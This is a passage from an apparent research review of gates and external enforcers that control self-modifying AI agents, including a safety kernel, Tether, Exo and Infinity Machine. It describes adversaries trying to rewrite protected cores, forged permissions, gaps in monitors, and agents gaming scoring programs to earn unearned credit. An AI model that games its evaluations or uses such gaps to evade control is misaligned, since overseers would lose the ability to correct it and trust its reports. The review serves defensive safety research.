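The 5 percent limit applies to each proposed change separately, so over 1,000 useless proposals the gate could still accept up to 50 on average. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, therefore divides one error budget among all the tests, however many there are. The kth test receives the budget divided by 3.39 · k · ln²(k + 1). With a total budget of 5 percent, the chance of wrongly accepting a useless change is limited to about 3 percent on the first test, 0.026 percent on the tenth and 0.0007 percent on the hundredth. A gate using ZayxShawn's bets would need 9 wins in a row to accept the first change, 21 for the tenth and 30 for the hundredth.

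Sengupta's gate records each decision and the budget it used in a certificate that an operator can audit. If the evidence is insufficient, the gate keeps the old version, possibly indefinitely. Sengupta also notes that an accepted change can alter the tasks and data on which the agent is judged, and that the agent may learn to propose changes that exploit the test. The gate includes a correction for the first problem, but it is unproven whether the overall guarantee still holds. Sengupta left the gate out of the live experiments because it took too long to run.

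Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how much improvement such gates give up. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a tolerated amount. They compared it with ZayxShawn's gate and with two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, an earlier gate that limits the chance of any false acceptance during a run. The table averages their results over three benchmarks and two language models, with 30 rounds of proposals per run.

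| Gate | Good changes accepted | Accepted changes that did not help | Final gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 50.6% | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| ZayxShawn | 8.4% | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 14.3% | 2.8% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, version 1 | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, version 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The strictest gates rejected almost every change. Version 1 accepted three changes across all its runs, and version 2 accepted none. TRUST rejected about six in seven good changes but still achieved the highest average gain, probably because a few good changes were enough and it accepted few changes that undid them.

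The gate that accepted any higher score produced almost as large a gain, although nearly half of the changes it accepted didn't help. Later improvements can make up for earlier mistakes in task performance, but they can't undo an untested deployment, so an operator who wants to protect rule A needs a stricter limit than these averages suggest.

TRUST's guarantee also allows small losses to accumulate. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 percentage points per change, so five accepted changes that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 in total, and none would count as an error. In their tests, however, the largest average fall was 0.27 points. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing test problems, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining how large that correction needs to be.

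None of these experiments measured safety, which can get worse as an agent learns. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that self-modification raised one agent's completion rate on unsafe tasks from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. A gate could count rule violations instead of solved problems, but rare violations take many tests to detect. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new version deploys untested code in fewer than one run in 10,000, the gate would need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

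### Allowing the agent only to tighten its limits

A third type of gate checks only changes to the agent's rules. The agent may add prohibitions or lower its limits, but it may never remove a prohibition or raise a limit. For example, it could lower a spending cap from £100 to £80 but could not raise it back to £100.

This gate is easy to build because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. It can keep every old enforcer and run each new one beside it, allowing an action only if all of them approve. The agent then can't gain permission for anything the old rules forbade, whatever it adds. But the gate doesn't protect the assumptions behind those rules, such as the assumption that the enforcer recognises every publishing tool. An agent can break that assumption by writing a new tool, and the gate won't stop it because no rule has been loosened.

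Tightening can leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to do. Suppose the agent controls the small water tank, whose valve must hold each new position for two steps. If the agent narrows the permitted range from 1–5 to 2–4, it can still keep the rule, but only by letting the level rise from 2 to 4 and fall back in a fixed cycle. If it then narrows the range to 2–3, no policy can keep the rule. At level 3, the agent has to close the valve, which takes the level to 2 and then, because the valve must stay closed, to 1. The gate would accept both changes because each new range lies inside the old one.

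Sengupta describes a similar failure in a coding agent with a limit on how many steps it could spend reading code before making an edit. With a hard limit, the agent got stuck in a loop while still looking for the fault and produced an empty patch. When the harness instead gave warnings and a short grace period, the same agent made its edit. This was a single case, but it shows that a stricter limit can stop useful work without making the agent safer. In Sengupta's design, a change that tightens this limit has to pass the statistical gate like any other change.

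The agent can avoid paralysis if it stops adding restrictions, but every mistaken restriction is permanent. Suppose each update has an independent 1 percent chance of forbidding a particular tool that the agent needs. The chance that the tool is still available after 300 updates is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and it approaches zero with further updates. The agent has a chance of keeping the tool forever only if the risk per update falls fast enough that the sum of the risks over all updates is finite, which is Scrivens's first condition applied to useful abilities.

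A fixed limit avoids this gradual loss. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes a gate that accepts a change only if it improves the agent's results by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity, roughly the variety of patterns it can learn, below a fixed cap. But the cap is meant to preserve the agent's ability to generalise from data, so it would not prevent an untested deployment.

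For an agent that can only tighten its limits, the gate could also check that some policy can still follow all the rules. A program can determine this for a finite model like the water tank. This check would prevent the failure at 2 to 3 but not every useless outcome, because an agent that can only wait still obeys most prohibitions. The gate could therefore also require the agent to complete a fixed set of ordinary tasks after each change. The agent could still lose abilities that those tasks don't test, and somebody outside the loop would have to restore them. The operator could let the agent tighten its rules without review and review only requests to loosen them. Whether an agent can preserve a safety property through repeated changes without any human input is still an open question, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*.

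## How well do systems with enforcement outside the agent hold up?

Zhang and colleagues' Corollary A1 is a reason to put the enforcer where the agent has no write access, and several developers built such systems in 2026. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describe systems in which an action takes effect only if a component outside the agent permits it.

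Other developers placed a modification gate outside the agent. *EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) gates changes to the agent's code, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gates changes to a research agent's prompts and tools, and *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gates changes to rules of behaviour that agents write for themselves. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules on agents that do not rewrite themselves, but its way of labelling events could help with agents that do.

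| System | Described by | What the agent can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | Dobrin and Chmiel | Ordinary modules of its own program | The kernel, its policy, the limits on autonomy |
| Antahkarana | Soni | Policy rules and, in a later release, ways of solving problems | The component that grants permission, the tests |
| Tether | Sistla and colleagues | Files that the rules allow it to change | The monitor and its rules |
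| Exo | Krentsel and colleagues | Tools, prompts, use of memory, the code that calls the model | Its history, stored credentials, the gate |
| Infinity Machine | Ganesan | Prompts, tools, skills, its improvement procedure | Scorers, hidden test data, the budget, the gate |
| Self-Healing Harness | Tayebati and colleagues | Rules of behaviour in a workspace | The evaluator, the test cases, the gate |

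In all six cases the developers tested their own system, although some used public benchmarks.

### Refusing changes to a protected core

The Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate program that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead. ARYA Labs, a company, uses it to control its own self-improving system, whose research loop modifies the system's components. Dobrin and Chmiel, who work there, require four properties of such a kernel:

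- *Process separation.* The kernel runs as its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, configuration or stored state.
- *Enforcement on the only path.* Every consequential action has to pass the kernel before it takes effect, so the agent has no say in whether to consult it.
- *Failing closed.* If the kernel is unreachable, or if nobody can verify its answer, the action does not go ahead. The agent also refuses to start without a working kernel.
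- *Signed evidence.* Every permitted action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check. The log needs signatures from a key that the operator holds and the kernel does not.

Process separation and the single path correspond to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Failing closed handles a crash of the enforcement kernel, and the signed log makes a compromise detectable. A compromised kernel could approve every request, but an outsider could use the log to recompute each decision from the rules and notice the difference.

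The developers put checkpoints in the web server, the application, the code that runs each tool and the client software so that no action could bypass the kernel. Any checkpoint can refuse an action. If the coding agent reorganised its harness and dropped the application's check, the web server would still check its deployment request.

In the main test, Dobrin and Chmiel ran the self-improving system on a replica of the company's production software, with an adversary trying to escape control. The adversary proposed 1,000 modifications. Of these, 704 were attempts to rewrite the protected core, which includes the policy, the limits on autonomy, the code that handles modifications and the kernel itself. The kernel refused all 704 and allowed the other 296, which changed ordinary modules. Dobrin and Chmiel then set the permitted level of autonomy to zero, and the kernel refused another 300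 modifications, 91 of them harmless.

The 296 approvals show that the kernel did not refuse the other 704 requests simply by refusing everything. In less realistic tests, the developers sent another 6,240 requests, many with forged or reused permissions. The compiled kernel handled 6,038 of these, including 3,015 forgeries, and none of the attacks succeeded.

The developers chose the 704 attempted attacks themselves, so the result can't be treated as if it came from a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Such a sample would have put the success rate below about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The variety of the attacks matters more than their number, because the kernel applies a fixed rule that any change to the core needs the operator's signed approval, and a second attempt of the same kind mostly tests the same code again. The developers acknowledge that the result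 doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment.

Every attempt also went through the system's real route for modifications and reached the kernel, so the test measured only whether the kernel refuses requests it receives. It did not test complete mediation, which would require that nothing can change the core without a request to the kernel. The developers address complete mediation with a checklist that rejects installations with a missing checkpoint and a background program that looks for permitted actions that skipped a checkpoint.

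Outsiders can use the published code to rerun the proofs and many of the smaller tests, but not the test with 1,000 modifications, which Dobrin and Chmiel report from the records of the company's larger system. Dobrin and Chmiel also did not confirm that the changes the kernel approved took lasting effect.

The kernel has no detailed policy on which changes outside the core are acceptable, and its developers list such a policy as future work. If the coding agent wrote a test runner that skipped half the tests, the kernel would treat the change as ordinary unless the operator had put the runner in the core.

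### A checker that has to fail

In a single-author preprint, Soni tries to show that the design of Antahkarana, openly available software for running agents, leaves no route around the enforcer. Before each action, a component called the control ring gives a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the ring issues a token for that one action. The effectors, the parts that act on the world, accept nothing without a token.

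Soni wrote a small model of this design, with clock ticks, verdicts, tokens, an effector and a supervisor that can pause or stop the agent. A program then visited every state the model can reach, 291 in all, and checked three rules:

- No action reaches the effector without a matching, unexpired token issued in the same tick.
- After the supervisor pauses or stops the agent, the agent takes no action in any later tick.
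- No token works twice.

All three are safety properties, and all held in every state. A faulty checker that never reports violations would have produced the same result, so Soni also ran the checker on deliberately broken versions of the model. One of them lets an action reach the effector without a token.

The checker searches states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is one that takes the fewest steps to reach. The missing token took 4 steps, an action after the supervisor's command took 8, and a reused token took 5. These broken models are part of the test suite, so the suite would fail if a later edit stopped the checker from detecting violations.

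Few safety claims come with a demonstration that the test could have failed. Soni's does, and the demonstration is easy to repeat, but it covers only three faults, all chosen by Soni. The summary table also lists six rules for the 291-state check, while the text describes only three.

The system can propose changes to its own policy, such as a new threshold or a new category of blocked actions. Proposals cannot refer to the control ring, the tests or the checker, so they cannot edit them. This restricted format avoids the difficulty that Rice's theorem creates for gates that judge arbitrary code. The gate only has to compare two numbers to decide whether a threshold went down.

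In Soni's example, the system proposed lowering the risk score at which a person is notified of an action from 0.80 to 0.59. Because this change tightens the policy, the gate could accept it without human approval once it had passed the tests. Loosening the policy would have required approval. The gate also compares each proposal's predicted effect with its effect on recorded data, and closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

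A later release lets the system improve its abilities as well. In one run, a small model raised its accuracy on held-out tasks from 20 to 70 percent by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one proposal that only raised the model's stated confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Soni checked the gate's logic over all 72 combinations of its inputs, and again tested broken versions, but did not verify the code that generates the proposals.

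Soni reports that the original rules held unchanged through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because as long as the model stays the same, the checker will return the same result for its 291 states however much the code changes.

### Labelling actions by what they do

Complete mediation is of little use if the enforcer misunderstands the actions it receives. For example, the labelling software for rule A had no event for the coding agent's new publishing tool. Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, labels a command by its effects on files and the network, so it does not need to know the command in advance. It works in four steps:

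1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, which keeps any changes away from the real files, and it holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the system calls, the requests that the command makes to the operating system.
3. It translates the system calls into a small set of abstract actions, such as copying a file or uploading one.
4. It checks these actions against the rules. If they comply, it makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them. It releases a network request only if everything the command has done so far complies.

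Tether also tracks where data has gone. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label has passed from the inventory to the report.

The same method could recognise that a new publishing tool uploads files to the server, although Sistla and colleagues did not test self-modifying agents. It would not restore the meaning of `test_pass`, because system calls can show that a test runner ran and wrote a result, but not that the result reflects the whole test suite.

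Sistla and colleagues replayed runs from two benchmarks in which a coding agent either does its task honestly or also pursues a harmful goal. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge each command, and gave Auto Mode Tether's rules as text.

| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Honest runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
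| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether's perfect score on LinuxArena makes it look like a clearer choice over Auto Mode than it is, since Auto Mode missed only two harmful runs and blocked a third as many honest ones. If a command searches every file on the computer, Tether counts the secret ones as read, even if the agent never uses their contents. This caution caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. Another 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not called for, which an operator might want to stop anyway.

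These figures cover only runs in which Tether can trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal monitor can detect the harm in 28.2 percent of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena, because recognising it requires judging content. One example is a malicious edit to a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Tether can block background processes and database connections but cannot yet follow what happens inside them. An operator would therefore have to forbid many ordinary ways for an agent to start a successor.

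The developers also refined the rules partly by trying them on benchmark traces, although they used no information about the harmful goals when they set up individual tasks. The score may therefore be lower on unfamiliar attacks. Recorded attackers also cannot adapt to the monitor. In a separate test, an adaptive language model tried to get past Tether in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the developers repaired the gaps it found.

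### From a verified model to running code

Proofs about these systems cover less than the software that operators run. In Soni's case, the proof covers the 291-state model, and a separate test links the model to the code. The test feeds traces to the model and fails if the model rejects one that the code produced. The model accepted a million artificial traces of legal behaviour and rejected one trace in which an action bypassed the control ring. A model that permitted everything would also have accepted the million traces, so only the one rejection tests whether the model forbids anything. In the live system, monitors check a sample of events and could miss a violation.

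The model also leaves out the learned function that gives each action its risk score. Suppose the coding agent requests an untested deployment and the function rates it as low risk. The control ring allows the request and issues a token, and the effector deploys the code. All three rules that Soni checked still hold, because they require permission for every action but don't specify which actions should get it.

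Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs, to prove a property of the function in the client software that decides whether to contact the kernel after a failure. The live system calls this same function, so the proof applies to the running code rather than to a separate model that could drift from it. But the function has only 12 possible cases, from one input with three values and two yes-or-no inputs. The code that signs permissions, keeps the log and evaluates the policy has tests but no proof. The proof also assumes that the client correctly detects whether the kernel is reachable, which its developers still have to confirm under heavy load.

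The developers' switch from Python to Rust shows what such tests can miss. Before the switch, the two versions gave identical output on 1,000 generated requests and rejected the same 17 kinds of attack. Afterwards, the developers began a daily comparison on the live system. The first run found nine differences that their routine checks had missed, some of which affected decisions.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their benchmark rules have seven properties for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory. Lean runs the rules from the same definitions that appear in the proofs, but the proofs start from abstract actions and don't cover the translation of system calls into those actions. The developers test that step by generating random file operations with known results,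 carrying them out in different ways and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They have found and fixed errors this way, but testing cannot show that none remain.

### Gates that enforce too little

For a modification gate, the corresponding weakness is the standard it applies. Exo lets an agent rewrite nearly all of its harness mid-task, and a protected component called the guardian decides whether the new version replaces the old one. Krentsel and colleagues prove that if the initial program has some property C, and the guardian accepts only programs with C, then every version has C when the guardian installs it. The proof is by induction, because each step either keeps the current program or installs one that the guardian has accepted.

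By default, C means that the program builds, so the guardian would accept a coding agent that builds but deploys untested code. Krentsel and colleagues say that this check guarantees neither correctness nor improvement, and they suggest stricter guardians for future work. Their experiments measured cost and task success. In one long computer-game task, Exo edited itself 16 times and spent about half as much on model use as two other agents. They did not test whether the protected part withstands an agent that tries to change it.

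Tayebati and colleagues set a stricter standard. After a failure, their agent writes a rule for its future behaviour. The gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which the agent had handled well in at least some respects. The gate keeps the rule if the score improves by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no measured score falls by 0.05 or more.

Across 16 runs on three benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replays led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, the new rule fixed the failure that had prompted it but damaged something that had worked before. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Since the gate checks at most two protected cases, some of the rules it kept may have done similar damage elsewhere.

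When a replay is impossible, the gate checks the next three sessions for the failure instead. If it has no history for the failure, it uses a baseline failure rate of 100 percent, so one session without the failure is enough for it to keep the rule. If a failure occurs in half of all sessions, the gate would therefore keep a rule that has no effect on it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). On Terminal-Bench, where replays were never available, the gate rejected no rules.

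Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over an unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check, which replays stored cases with all the rules in force, missed this because it flags drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Tayebati and colleagues give figures by quarter for only five runs. The advantage also fell in one of the other four, from 0.250 to −0.125, but that run covered just ten tasks and averaged seven active rules in both the first and last quarters.

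A new rule is already in force during its trial, because the gate has to measure its effect. The gate can therefore discard the rule only after it has been active. This is acceptable for a rule about how to search a database, but a rule that leads to an untested deployment might cause harm before the gate rejects it.

The Infinity Machine's gate has a shorter record. It limits how many files a change may touch and rejects any change that lowers test scores beyond a small margin or raises costs by more than half. Ganesan, an independent researcher, reports that only one change the system had derived from its own experience reached the gate. It scored 0.944 against the existing version's 0.927 but cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. All the discoveries he reports came from the original version, and it is unknown how the gate would perform over a long series of accepted changes.

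The system's scoring programs caused more trouble. The agents could not edit them, but in four incidents they received credit for results that did not deserve it. Two of the scoring programs that Ganesan wrote could be exploited for a full round of the search before he fixed them. Eight of the 39 runs that scored higher than their starting point owed some or all of the gain to such faults. In two of the incidents, the agents mentioned the loophole in their reports. Ganesan notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), an earlier system of self-modifying coding agents, also produced agents that gamed its tests.

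In the system's autonomous mode, an agent writes the scoring program. The protected kernel runs this program on examples with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final result without seeing the program. In one of three such runs, the scoring was reversed, so worse solutions earned more points. Every check passed because the checks tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly.

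Keeping an enforcer out of the agent's reach protects a mistaken rule as well as a correct one. If an engineer accidentally swapped `edit` and `test_pass` in the machine for rule A, the enforcer would allow deployments after an untested edit and refuse them after a passing test, and the agent could neither alter nor bypass it.

### What the enforcer itself relies on

An enforcer outside the agent still depends on the computer it runs on and the people who control it. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the operator's machines and network are trustworthy. The adversary in their tests could forge permissions and create its own keys, but they assumed, without testing, that it could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that supplies the policy. The kernel also cannot stop an operator who signs a harmful policy. A scheme that requires several people to sign exists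 only as a prototype.

Tether's trusted parts include the operating system kernel, the system-call recorder, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's compiler. Sistla and colleagues assume that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and they exclude sandbox escapes and attacks on the operating system. Their results therefore show how well the monitor checks an agent that does none of these things.

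The other developers make similar assumptions. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden test data or escape the sandbox, but he didn't search the records systematically for such attempts.

The trusted part can also be large. The core of Exo, which includes its protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the agent's initial program, which the agent may rewrite. Anderson required a monitor small enough to verify, but Krentsel and colleagues do not report verifying the core.

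Their proof that the agent's history survives every rewrite assumes that all access to the stored data goes through the protected mechanisms. They note that Exo's developer configuration gives broad write access and does not enforce this. The proof would therefore not apply to an operator who used that configuration, even though the software is the same.
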